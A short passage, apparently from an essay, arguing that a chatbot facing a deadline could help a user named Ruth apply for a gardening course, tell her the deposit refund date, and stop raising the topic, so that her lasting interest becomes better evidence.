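Sometimes there is also no time to wait. Suppose applications for Ruth's gardening course close on Friday. If her chatbot waits a month to see whether her interest lasts, she misses this year's course. It could instead help her apply, tell her the last date she can get her deposit back, and stop bringing up gardens until then. The form would take her an evening, and if she were still talking about the course on that date, her interest would be much better evidence than it is now.
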